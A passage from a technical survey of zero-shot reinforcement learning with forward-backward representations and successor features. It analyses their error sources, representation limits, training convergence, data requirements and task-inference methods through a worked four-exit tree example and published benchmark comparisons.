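They then divide each method's loss into three sources: an imperfect search for the best policy, an inaccurate description of the reward, and errors in the learned network. The first affects GPI if its library lacks a suitable policy. Universal successor features avoid that search, but the second still affects them if the reward isn't a weighted sum of their features. In a small four-room grid where they could calculate every error exactly, the methods had similar total errors from different sources. To choose between the methods, a designer therefore has to consider which kind of error the intended tasks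 are likely to cause, not just the methods' structure.

### Predicting features instead of states

To train FB, the agent compares each move with unrelated states from the data, most of which have little to do with that move in a large environment. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, instead train a network to predict learned features of the states that a policy will visit. Their method has one encoder $f$ for the current state and another, $g$, for describing tasks. A predictor $T$ learns to satisfy

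$$T(f(s),a,z) \approx g(s') + \gamma\,T(f(s'),a',z)$$

so it approximates the successor features of $g$ under $\pi_z$. A second predictor does the reverse, using $g$ to predict $f$, which trains the task encoder. The two encoders can hold different information. For a walking robot, $f$ might need every joint angle, while $g$ might need only the robot's place in the building.

Constant features could satisfy this equation, as with ordinary successor features. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method avoids this solution if the predictors learn faster than the encoders, because the encoders then keep the variation they started with. Their practical version also penalises correlated features. In its simplest form, the analysis connecting the method to the successor measure assumes that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back, which is often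 false for a robot that can fall over.

The comparison covers eight methods on 65 tasks, with similar networks and tuning for each method. The table shows average returns (out of 1,000) on simulated movement tasks and average success rates on navigation and object-handling tasks.

| Test | Hilbert features | FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, from images | 391 | 456 | 629 |
| Movement, from body measurements | 620 | 648 | 661 |
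| Navigation and handling, from images | 32.6% | 39.9% | 41.3% |
| Navigation and handling, from body measurements | 38.0% | 39.0% | 38.0% |

The Hilbert agent in this comparison used its learned space as features for successor predictions. TD-JEPA had a large advantage only on image-based movement tasks. A related method that predicted several steps ahead under the behaviour policy scored 582 on those tasks, so most of TD-JEPA's improvement over FB did not require predictions for the agent's own policies. Those predictions added at most the last 47 points.

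### Searching over possible futures

Proto successor measures avoid the circular definition of $F$ and $\pi_z$ by separating the possible futures from the choice among them. Di Ventura and colleagues describe the method, which uses the fact that the successor measures of all policies satisfy the same linear equations. It can therefore write each one as

$$m^{\pi}(s,a,s^+) = \Phi(s,a,s^+)^\top y + b(s,a,s^+)$$

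where $\Phi$ and $b$ are the same for every policy and only the vector $y$ differs. The agent learns these functions by predicting where a varied collection of policies leads, without trying to make any of them optimal.

In the tree, every trip from S ends at one of the four exits after two moves. The discounted visits to the exits therefore always add up to 0.81, and each non-negative combination with that total corresponds to at least one policy. When B's reward rises to 9, the agent maximises $4m_A + 9m_B + 6m_C$ under these constraints. The solution puts all 0.81 visits on B, for a value of 7.29. The agent finds this solution without having stored or trained on a policy that goes left and takes B.

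This is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, but the practical method only approximates it. It replaces the strict rule against negative visits with a penalty, and uses averages over the training data in place of the true starting distribution. The agent must also search again for every new reward, whereas FB computes one average. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore place the method near the boundary of zero-shot learning. Its advantage is that training avoids taking a maximum over estimated values, a step that can make learning unstable.

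### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some objectives depend on the agent's whole pattern of visits. A patrol robot might need to visit all four exits equally often. No reward function makes FB do this in the tree, because FB's policies always take the highest-valued action and so use the same exit on every trip.

Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. The policy becomes

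$$\pi_z(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(F(s,a,z)^\top z + H_z(s,a)\big)$$

where $H_z$ is the randomness that the agent can expect in its future choices. After a change of scale, all task vectors fit inside a ball of radius 1. The direction of $z$ then encodes the reward, and its length controls how random the policy is. A vector at the centre gives a uniformly random policy, and vectors near the surface give nearly deterministic ones.

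An exact version of this family provably contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any objective that varies smoothly with the agent's visits. The proof doesn't show which $z$ selects that policy, so the agent has to search. In the experiments, it drew 1,024 task vectors, estimated each policy's visits and kept the best policy. A separate generative model made these estimates more accurate but required extra training.

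In a simple two-dimensional environment, soft FB scored 0.90 for covering states and actions evenly, compared with 0.37 for ordinary FB with the same search and generative model. Both scored 0.99 with ordinary rewards. The gain was proportionally smaller for a simulated four-legged robot. Soft FB raised the score from 10.1 to 19.1 when the objective was to vary both states and actions, but only from 13.4 to 14.4 when the objective was to vary states alone. Much of the improvement on the first objective could therefore come from random actions that don't take the robot to many new states.

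## Which rewards a finite representation can serve, and whether training converges

The proof that a forward-backward representation gives optimal policies assumes that $F$ and $B$ are exact. In practice, the task vector has perhaps 50 or 128 numbers, too few to describe every reward. Training also has to fit $F$ to policies that change whenever $F$ does. How much these problems hurt performance depends on the rewards the agent will face. An agent can sometimes do better by learning about a single policy.

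### What a projection leaves out

Successor-feature methods use regression on the training data to replace the true reward with the closest weighted sum of their features, $\hat r = \phi^\top z$. FB does much the same with the coordinates of $B$, because any part of the reward uncorrelated with all of them adds nothing to the task vector.

In one version of the four-exit tree, the representation has two features: the old reward function (4, 0, 6, 0) and a constant feature that is 1 at every exit. If the data contain all four exits equally often and B's reward rises to 9, the best fit to the new reward at each exit is 4.33 plus one sixth of the old reward.

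| Exit | True reward | Fitted reward | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 9 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| C | 6 | 5.33 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 | 4.33 | −4.33 |

An agent that plans perfectly for the fitted reward goes right and leaves by C, earning 4.86 instead of 7.29. More reward samples would not help, because the fitted reward is already the best fit these features allow.

The remainder does harm only if it changes a decision. If C's reward had risen from 6 to 9 and B's had stayed at 0, the fitted rewards would be 5.33 at A, 8.11 at C and −0.22 at B and D. All four are wrong, but the agent still goes right and takes C, which is optimal.

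### Splitting the error

Di Ventura and colleagues separate the error into inference, reward and approximation errors. One way to see the split is to start from an action's optimal value and move step by step to the number the network outputs. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy the agent selects and $\hat Q$ the network's estimate:

$$Q^*_r - \hat Q = \underbrace{(Q^*_r - Q^{\hat\pi}_r)}_{\text{inference}} + \underbrace{(Q^{\hat\pi}_r - Q^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r})}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{(Q^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r} - \hat Q)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

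In the example, going left has an optimal value of 7.29. The selected policy takes A at L, so its true value for going left is 3.24, and the inference error is 7.29 − 3.24 = 4.05. The fitted reward of 5 at A raises the computed value to 4.05, so the reward error is 3.24 − 4.05 = −0.81. If the network also predicts 0.7 visits to A instead of 0.81, its estimate is 3.5, and the approximation error is 4.05 − 3.5 = 0.55.

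Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so a small total doesn't mean each part is small. The labels can also mislead about causes. The largest error here counts as an inference error because the agent selected a poor policy, but it selected that policy because the fitted reward was wrong.

### How many dimensions an exact representation needs

Two features were too few because the four exits can have four independent rewards. Touati and Ollivier showed that one dimension per state-action pair is enough for arbitrary rewards in a finite environment. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove that fewer dimensions are not enough.

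For any policy $\pi$, the successor matrix over the $n$ state-action pairs is $M^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$. The inverse exists because $x = \gamma P^\pi x$ only when $x = 0$. Each entry of $P^\pi x$ is a weighted average of the entries of $x$, so its absolute value is at most the largest absolute value in $x$. Since $\gamma < 1$, every entry of $\gamma P^\pi x$ is strictly below that maximum in absolute value if $x$ is nonzero, so the two vectors can't be equal.

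An invertible $n \times n$ matrix has rank $n$, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. For each task vector, FB writes this matrix (with each column divided by the data distribution) as the product of an $n \times d$ matrix of forward vectors and a $d \times n$ matrix of backward vectors. That product has rank at most $d$, so $d$ must be at least $n$.

If rewards depend only on the state, then by the same argument the representation needs one dimension per state, or seven in the tree. If only the exits can carry a reward, four are enough, as in the earlier example. For a building with 10,000 locations and four actions, the representation would need 40,000 dimensions to handle rewards that depend on both location and action. In a continuous environment, no finite number is enough.

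A finite representation therefore cannot be exact for most practical problems, but this may not be what limits performance. Zheng and colleagues varied the dimension of a simplified FB method between 25 and 512 and found that larger values did not consistently improve performance. Fifty dimensions were enough for simulated movement tasks, and 128 worked better than 512 in some navigation and object-handling domains.

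The structure of the rewards probably explains why so few dimensions can work. If every state-action pair in the building had an independent random reward, 50 features would capture on average only 0.125% of the reward's squared size. But a reward for being close to the archive varies gradually across the building, and a few dozen well-chosen features may describe it closely.

### How large the errors can get

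Zheng and colleagues also prove that with too few dimensions ($d < n$), the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some reward. Some nonzero reward then has a task vector of zero, so the agent predicts a value of zero for every action, even though the true values can't all be zero.

With the two features above, one such reward is −3 at A, 14 at B, 2 at C and −13 at D. Going left and taking B would earn 0.81 × 14 = 11.34, but the agent predicts 0. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000.

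The error can be arbitrarily large only because the rewards can be. If every reward is at most $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, every true value is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. The prediction is zero, so the error has the same bound. If we scale the example's rewards so that the largest is 1, the error is 0.81. The scaling doesn't change which policy is best or what share of the possible return the agent loses.

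With bounded rewards, the result shows that for some tasks with nonzero reward, the representation fails completely at prediction and gives the agent no information about which action is better. Zheng and colleagues present the result as a correction to Touati and Ollivier, who had bounded the loss in terms of the approximation error. But that bound also grows in proportion to $r_{\max}$, so the two results are compatible.

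### An update that is not a contraction

When an agent learns successor predictions for a fixed policy, each update combines the current visit with $\gamma$ times the predictions at the next state. If two sets of predictions differ by at most 1 anywhere, they differ by at most $\gamma$ after one exact update. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two sets of predictions. Repeated exact updates therefore converge to the same predictions from any starting point.

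FB's update is not a contraction, because changing $F$ also changes the policy whose future it has to predict. Zheng and colleagues prove this by rotating all the forward and backward vectors together, and swapping two coordinates shows the same thing in the tree. Suppose one representation gives each exit its own coordinate, and a second is the same except that the first two coordinates are swapped in every forward and backward vector. The products $F^\top B$ are the same, so the two make identical predictions. But for the task vector (4, 9, 6, 0), the first takes B at L and the second takes A, so their predictions at S differ after the next update. The distance between their predictions has grown from zero, which can't happen with a contraction.

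This rules out the standard proof of convergence but, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that training fails to converge. Whether it converges remains open. In this example, the swapped representation is harmless. It gives the task vector (9, 4, 6, 0) for the same rewards, so the agent still takes B.

In one special case, FB's policies do converge. Suppose $B$ is fixed, it has enough independent dimensions for every reward, and all updates are exact. Multiply both sides of the update by the reward $r_z$ that $z$ encodes, weight by the data distribution and add up over future states. The result is

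$$F_{k+1}(s,a,z)^\top z = r_z(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} F_k(s',a',z)^\top z$$

This is value iteration, which converges. Once the values are close enough to correct, the policy changes only between equally good actions. If there are no such ties, the policy stays fixed, and $F$ converges too because it predicts the future under that policy.

Practical training differs from this case because it learns $B$ at the same time, with too few dimensions and approximate updates. Near-ties make small errors more disruptive. If A's reward is 5 and B's is 5.01, a tiny error at L can move all 0.81 predicted visits from one exit to the other. The best value from S changes by only 0.008, so Q-learning is hardly affected, but $F$ must now predict very different visits.

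### A test with three states

To test whether FB converges, Zheng and colleagues trained it in an environment with three states and three actions. From the start state, one action stays put and the other two lead to states the agent can never leave. The representation had nine dimensions, one per state-action pair, so limited rank could not prevent convergence. They also calculated the training target exactly for the current policy, whereas ordinary FB estimates it from samples.

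After 100,000 training steps, the squared error in FB's successor predictions was still about 0.04, and the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the learned one was 0.01. One-step FB, the simplified version, reached errors of at most $10^{-7}$ on its own targets within 40,000 steps. FB's failure persisted with different learning rates, network designs, losses and levels of policy randomness, and it also occurred in a ring of five states with random transitions.

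These errors may matter little for behaviour. If the optimal policy always takes one action, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to taking that action 99% of the time. Some of the error may also come from the test, because the researchers replaced FB's greedy policy with a softened one that sometimes takes worse actions. FB's predictions therefore cannot match the optimal values exactly.

The paper's headline result, that one-step FB's errors are $10^5$ times smaller than FB's, also needs careful interpretation. Most of the measures compare each method with its own target, and one-step FB's target is easier because it is a single fixed matrix. The measure that the researchers consider directly comparable is the error in how the values respond when all rewards are rescaled or increased by a constant. This error was $10^{-4}$ for FB and $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for one-step FB, which is 20,000 times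 smaller.

Even this test favours one-step FB. Its predicted values are $F^\top z$, and $F$ doesn't depend on $z$, so doubling $z$ doubles the values whatever $F$ contains. FB, by contrast, has to learn that doubling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Predictions for the behaviour policy alone

One-step FB makes two changes to the original method. The forward function no longer takes $z$ as an input, and the next action in the training loss comes from the data instead of from $\pi_z$. The learned functions then satisfy

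$$F_\beta(s,a)^\top B_\beta(s') \approx \frac{M^{\pi_\beta}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The agent still computes a task vector by averaging the reward times the backward vectors, so $F_\beta(s,a)^\top z$ is the behaviour policy's action value under the new reward. It then acts greedily on these values, which is one round of policy improvement. With continuous actions, a separate policy network learns to choose high-valued actions, and a penalty can keep it close to the actions in the data.

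This removes the circular definition but brings back the errors that come from storing a single policy. When the reward for B is 9, the agent still goes right at S if the behaviour policy always took A at L, but it goes left and takes B if the data came from random actions.

### Results in ten domains

Zheng and colleagues compared one-step FB with FB and several other methods on 46 tasks in ten domains. The other methods included Laplacian features, Hilbert representations, BYOL-γ (which learns to predict features of future states) and ICVF (which learns features from the chances of reaching one state while heading for another). All the methods trained on stored transitions without rewards, then received 100,000 transitions labelled with rewards for each task. The first four rows of the table give average returns, out of 1,000 for the three moving bodies and 250 for the arm, and the other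 rows give success rates in percent.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Arm reaching for targets | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Cube, drawer and window | 6 | 8 | 19 |
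| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Cube, drawer and window, from images | 13 | 16 | 4 |

One-step FB scored higher than FB in eight of the ten domains and lower in the other two, walker and teleporter. The difference was larger than both methods' standard deviations across runs in only three domains: the cheetah, the four-legged robot and the arm, where one-step FB scored higher.

The paper reports average improvements of both 1.4 times and 24%. The first figure matches the mean of the ten ratios between the methods' scores, 1.43. In this mean, the rise from 2% to 3% in moving a cube counts more than the rise from 271 to 378 on the cheetah. The four-legged robot and the arm contribute most, and without them the mean ratio is 1.18. None of the usual averages of these ten results gives 24%. The median ratio is 1.28, the geometric mean is 1.34, and the total score is 50% higher.

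FB may also have been unusually weak in this comparison. It averaged about 306 on the three moving bodies here, but 648 on movement tasks from body measurements in the comparison by Bagatella and colleagues. The two sets of tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that implementation and tuning matter a lot. Zheng and colleagues did tune both FB methods for each domain, over the same ranges of settings, and found one-step FB sensitive to several of those settings.

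Other methods performed much better than one-step FB on goal-reaching tasks when the agent received exact state measurements instead of images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that when the reward is at a single goal, one-step FB's task vector is based on little more than one backward vector. Hilbert representations and ICVF learn how far states are from goals, which is more useful for such tasks.

### Why one policy's predictions can be enough

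One-step FB accepts a larger inference error to reduce the approximation error. It skips the later rounds of policy improvement, but it can learn the predictions for its one policy more accurately. Whether this is better overall depends on how much the later rounds would have improved the policy. If the data contain varied behaviour, a single round may be enough to find a good policy, as it was with random data when B's reward rose to 9.

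One-step FB also has a more reliable training target than FB. In FB, $\pi_z$ may pick a next action that the data do not contain in that state, so no recorded transition corrects the network's prediction of where the action leads. If the prediction is too favourable, the policy picks the action more often and the error spreads to earlier states. One-step FB trains its predictions using only next actions from the data. Its policy can still choose a poorly predicted action later, but that choice doesn't affect the predictions.

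A limited number of dimensions can also give a more accurate approximation when they represent only one policy. For a single successor matrix, singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, gives the most accurate approximation at any chosen rank. FB has to use the same backward vectors for every policy in its family, but the best vectors for a policy that goes left may differ from those for one that goes right.

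Zheng and colleagues made both changes at once, so their benchmark does not show which of these advantages mattered most. Bagatella and colleagues found that a different method based on the behaviour policy also did much better than FB on image-based movement tasks.

### The best features near a reference policy

In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) identifies which features are most useful for future tasks when an agent can use only a few. The result applies to agents that stay close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the one that collected the data. The objective includes a penalty of $T$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, the same kind of penalty as in linear reinforcement learning, and the analysis assumes that $T$ is large.

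Under this assumption, the agent needs successor features for $\pi_0$ only. It uses them to estimate the values $\hat Q$ of $\pi_0$ under the new reward, then raises the probabilities of better actions in proportion to $e^{\hat Q/T}$. Ollivier shows that the resulting return $G$, with the penalty included, is

$$G^{\hat\pi} = G^{\pi_0} + \frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\Big(\|Q^{\pi_0}\|_A^2 - \|\hat Q - Q^{\pi_0}\|_A^2\Big) + O(1/T^2)$$

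$\|f\|_A^2$ is the average, over the data, of the squared difference between each action's value and the average value in that state under $\pi_0$. An error that raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount therefore adds nothing to $\|f\|_A^2$.

The formula also gives a theoretical reason to stop after one round of improvement. Near the reference policy, acting on that policy's own values is optimal up to an error of order $1/T^2$.

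The best features are the reward functions that, relative to their size, create the largest differences in value between actions. In the tree with a uniform reference policy, a feature that is 1 at A and −1 at B makes one action at L worth 0.9 and the other −0.9. The constant feature in the earlier example doesn't affect any choice between exits, so it wasted one of the two dimensions.

Ollivier compared features by their expected performance on three kinds of random task: random rewards everywhere, a single random goal, and a few rewards of random size and sign scattered among the states. The same features were best for all three, which is useful when the designer does not know whether future rewards will be dense or sparse.

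In a deterministic environment with $\gamma$ close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of $M + M^*$, where $M$ is the successor matrix of the reference policy over state-action pairs and $M^*$ is its time-reversed counterpart. These features describe long-range patterns in the reward. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the best features describe short-range differences instead.

Laplacian features come from a similar calculation done in a different order. It first averages each step with its time reversal, then finds the patterns that change most slowly. Ollivier's calculation computes the long-run visits first and then averages the two directions. The two methods agree if every transition is as likely as its reverse under the reference policy, but in general they differ.

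Laplacian features and Ollivier's criterion can lead to very different conclusions. On a one-way circular track with a single available action, Laplacian features would still favour rewards that change slowly around the track, but by Ollivier's criterion no feature has any value because the agent has no decision to make.

FB's backward vectors also differ from the optimal features, but Ollivier notes that FB and Laplacian features come closest to them among the methods in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*. That may explain why those two did best in that paper's experiments. Ollivier also proves that the average size of the Bellman errors across tasks depends only on the number of independent features, so a designer can't use those errors to choose between two sets of features of the same size.

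The large penalty keeps the agent's policy within a distance of order $1/T$ from the reference policy, so the theorem is most accurate when the agent has the least room to improve. It is unclear how well the approximation holds for weaker penalties. The random tasks also don't reflect any knowledge of the real ones, so a designer with such knowledge might choose better features. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features from data.

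### Changing the task description or the training signal

All these methods describe a reward through linear averages. Auto-regressive features remove this restriction by computing the task vector in stages. According to Ollivier, the finer features of a task can then depend on the coarser ones already computed, which makes the description nonlinear.

In the tree, a first number could record whether the left or right exits have the higher average reward. If the left exits do, a second number could compare A with B, and otherwise it could compare C with D. For the rewards (4, 9, 6, 0), the left side averages 6.5 and the right side 3, so the second number compares A with B and shows that B is better. Two numbers are enough to find the best route here, whereas the two fixed features above led to C.

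A staged description can still omit information the agent needs. With rewards of 5 at A and B, 9 at C and 0 at D, the left side (A and B) has the higher average, so the second number never describes C and the agent earns 4.05 instead of 7.29. The designer or the training procedure still has to choose a first stage that suits the likely tasks.

Another approach, latent dynamics prediction, keeps the linear description but learns its features by predicting how they will change. One network turns states into features, and another predicts the features of a later state from the current features and action. A regularisation term keeps the features uncorrelated and on the same scale to stop them from collapsing to a constant.

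BYOL-γ is a method of this kind that predicts states several steps ahead under the behaviour policy. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a Laplacian agent that had the same kind of regularisation but only made the features of consecutive states similar, with no network for predicting changes. The two scored almost the same on the walker, the cheetah and the arm, and BYOL-γ did slightly better on the four-legged robot. On the other four domains without images, BYOL-γ raised the success rate from 9% to 21%, 3% to 16%, 6% to 13% and 4% to 15%.

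BYOL-γ did better than FB in three of the ten domains, tied in one and did worse in six. It scored 496 on the four-legged robot, about twice FB's 246, but only 227 on the walker, compared with FB's 400.

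## Training data, reward samples and adaptation in pretrained agents

Researchers often call pretrained agents such as FB behavioural foundation models, by loose analogy with the large models that people adapt to many language tasks. These agents need transitions to learn from and some information about the new reward. In most of the comparisons so far, they had plenty of both, but a delivery robot might have only records of its old trips to the laboratory, and somebody might have to label rewards by hand.

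### Actions missing from the data

FB's training relies partly on predictions for actions missing from the data, and no recorded move can correct those predictions. Suppose the data from the four-exit tree never include leaving by B. For the old rewards, the network might wrongly predict that leaving L by B leads to 1.5 discounted visits to A. With A's reward at 4, the estimated value of leaving by B is 6, compared with 3.6 for leaving by A. The estimated value of going left then rises to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than the 4.86 for going right, so the agent goes left, takes B and earns nothing.

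Jeen measured this problem in a simulated maze. As the dataset became smaller or less varied, FB's predicted values rose, although its policies earned little reward. Jeen also removed every leftward action from a varied dataset. The remaining data contained enough information to reach two goals, but after a million training steps FB could reach neither.

The remedy comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning a single task from stored data. Jeen adds a penalty to FB's usual loss:

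$$L = L_{\text{FB}} + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\mu,\,z}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D,\,z}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big] - H(\mu)\Big)$$

The distribution $\mu$ gives more weight to actions with high predicted values, $H(\mu)$ measures its randomness, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term in the brackets lowers values that look too high, and the second raises the values of actions in the data $D$. Unlike CQL, this method adjusts values for many task vectors at once. In the maze without leftward actions, the value-conservative agent reached both goals.

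A second version, the measure-conservative agent, lowers the predicted visits $F^\top B$ for unfamiliar actions instead of their values. This is cautious only if rewards are never negative, and Jeen assumes they aren't. If A carried a penalty of 20, predicting few visits to A would make an unfamiliar action look safe even if it led there.

Jeen tested the agents on 17 tasks in four environments. The training data came from an explorer that seeks novelty, an explorer that learns distinct skills, and random actions. The table shows average returns after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

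| Training data | FB | Measure-conservative | Value-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions from each source | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full dataset of random actions only | 111 | 133 | 131 |

With little data, the value-conservative agent scored 49% higher than FB and 20% higher than CQL, even though CQL trained separately on each task using that task's rewards. With the full datasets, the gain over FB shrank to 4%. More data improved FB much more than the penalty did. All the scores are probably a little optimistic, because Jeen took them from the point in training where each agent did best on the test tasks. Nobody could identify that point before knowing the rewards.

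Data collected for a single task were even harder to learn from. On two simulated bodies with this kind of data, FB reached only 10% of CQL's score, while the conservative versions reached 56% and 68%. Jeen suspects that narrow data need a more carefully chosen $\alpha$.

### Which tasks to practise

FB must also train on made-up tasks, and the usual method draws their task vectors in random directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that in high dimensions most of these tasks barely distinguish between behaviours.

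Let $\psi^\pi$ be the discounted features that policy $\pi$ collects from the start, so that its return on task $z$ is $z^\top\psi^\pi$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $\psi^\pi$ across policies, the variance of their returns on that task is $z^\top\Sigma z$. A random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions has $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I/d$, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_\pi(z^\top\psi^\pi)\big] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}$$

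If extra dimensions add no new variety in behaviour, the numerator stays the same, and going from 50 to 1,000 dimensions makes the typical difference in return about 4.5 times smaller. Scaling down a reward doesn't change the best policy, so this would be harmless if the network's errors shrank equally. But Bendib and colleagues argue that in practice training noise swamps the smaller differences.

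They instead take stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features in each and scale the total to length 1. The resulting vector defines a task that rewards what the agent was doing in that stretch. They fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and draw practice tasks from it. In the tree, with one feature per exit, a trip to C gives the task (0, 0, 1, 0). If the data contain no trip to B, no recorded trip gives a task that favours B.

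Bendib and colleagues tested this method with several kinds of features on three simulated bodies. It did better than random directions in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two, with an average gain of 20%. At 750 and 1,000 dimensions, agents trained on random directions almost failed on two of the bodies, while agents trained with the new method did not. Adding random tasks back into the mixture usually reduced performance.

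Borsa and colleagues had found that practising on more varied task vectors helped, but their room had only four object types, so few directions were irrelevant. The new tests also used ordinary movements such as walking, running and jumping. Unusual combinations of rewards and penalties could benefit less, because few stretches of the recorded data would resemble them.

### Exploring while the representation is still learning

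If no suitable dataset exists, the agent has to collect its own. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained FB in simulation for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. When the agent explored by following random task vectors, its behaviour stayed narrow and it dragged its feet. Adding a second value function that favoured natural movement reduced the dragging but narrowed the behaviour further, perhaps because standing still scored well.

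FB-MEBE sends the agent back to states it has rarely reached. It fits a density $q(s)$ to the states in memory and weights each one by $q(s)^{-\beta}$, with $\beta = 2$. The agent picks a state using these weights, then follows the policy for reaching it, $z = B(s)$. Suppose 90% of stored states involve slow walking and 10% fast walking, over equally wide ranges of speed. The weighting raises the chance of picking a fast-walking state from 10%, under uniform sampling, to 90%.

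This strategy earned the highest average return on 17 tasks that required the robot to move at a given velocity, with the clearest gains at high speeds. On body-tilting tasks, it only matched the version that picked stored states evenly, and it did worse at small tilts, which the robot reaches without special effort. Hu and colleagues measured rarity only in horizontal velocity for the first set of tasks and only in body orientation for the second, which gave the agent a strong hint about what the later rewards would depend on.

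The policies then ran on a real Go2 without further training. The robot followed joystick commands for speed, tilt and height, including combinations such as walking forward with its body pitched by 15°. The hardware test was a demonstration, and the comparisons with other methods took place in simulation.

BFM-Zero (2025) had already applied FB to a real humanoid robot, using recordings of human movement to steer both exploration and the learned policies towards natural motion. This is a sensible choice for humanoids because large collections of such recordings exist. Hu and colleagues had no equivalent for four-legged robots, which is why exploration mattered so much.

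### When the closest reward gives the wrong policy

A pretrained agent's task can be specified by a goal state or a movement to track, but a reward function is usually given as a set of states labelled with their rewards. Bendib and colleagues used 5,120 labelled states per task, and other studies have used 10,000 or more. The agent then fits the task vector to these rewards by least squares. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a task vector that fits the reward less well can select a better policy.

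This can happen when the best states are rare. Suppose the agent in the tree has a constant feature and a second feature that is 0 at A, 3 at B, −2 at C and 2 at D. The rewards at these states are 4, 9, 6 and 0, respectively. C and D each make up 45% of the labelled states, and A and B only 5% each. Least squares mostly fits C and D, so it gives the second feature a negative weight. It predicts a reward of 5.8 at C and only 0.1 at B, so the agent goes right and earns 4.86. A positive weight would fit the rewards less well but would rank B first, and the agent would earn 7.29.

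A short calculation separates the two things that matter. Let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward, $\hat\pi$ its best policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy for the true reward $r$. Write $\hat M$ and $M^*$ for the future visits of the two policies from the start. Then

$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} = (M^* - \hat M)\,r \;\le\; (M^* - \hat M)(r - \hat r) \;\le\; \|M^* - \hat M\|_1\,\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$, so $(M^* - \hat M)\,\hat r$ can't be positive. The loss is zero if either the rewards or the visits match. Least squares fits only the rewards.

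Tu and colleagues can't compare the visits directly, because they don't know the best policy. Their method, BLS, tries to preserve the ranking of the states instead. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward group $G$ and the rest, $N$, then starts from the least-squares solution $\hat z$ and reduces

$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)^\top z - \phi(s)^\top \hat z)^2\big]$$

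The first two terms raise the lowest fitted rewards in $G$ and lower the highest in $N$. The last term keeps the fitted rewards close to the original fit. In the example, with only B in the high group and a small enough $\lambda$, the weight on the second feature becomes positive and the agent goes left. BLS can't help if B and D have the same features, since every task vector then gives both exits the same reward.

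The method improved performance on 18 of 20 dense-reward tasks with standard simulated bodies and on 42 of 45 with a simulated humanoid. Results in mazes were more mixed. FB's success rate rose from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze and fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in another. The method also requires choosing the threshold and $\lambda$, and the best $\lambda$ depends on whether rewards are dense or sparse.

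*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward a policy would receive by using $F^\top B$ to reweight the labelled states. The agent can then search for a better task vector without acting in the environment. According to Tu and colleagues, the method keeps the chosen policy close to recorded trajectories, which may be far from the best ones for the new task.

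### Finding the reward by acting

Sometimes nobody can label stored states, and the agent learns about the reward only by collecting it. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the pretrained policies do the exploring. After every step, their agent updates an estimate $\hat w$ of the reward weights and a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top$ that records which features it has seen. It then follows the policy with the highest optimistic score:

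$$z_t = \arg\max_z\;\psi(s_t,z)^\top \hat w + \beta\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^\top V^{-1}\psi(s_t,z)}$$

The first term is the policy's predicted return. The second is a bonus for visiting features whose rewards are still uncertain.

This makes a big difference in the tree. With one feature per exit, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 8$, a policy leading to an exit that pays $r$ and has had $n$ visits scores

$$0.81\left(\frac{n\,r}{n+1} + \frac{8}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right)$$

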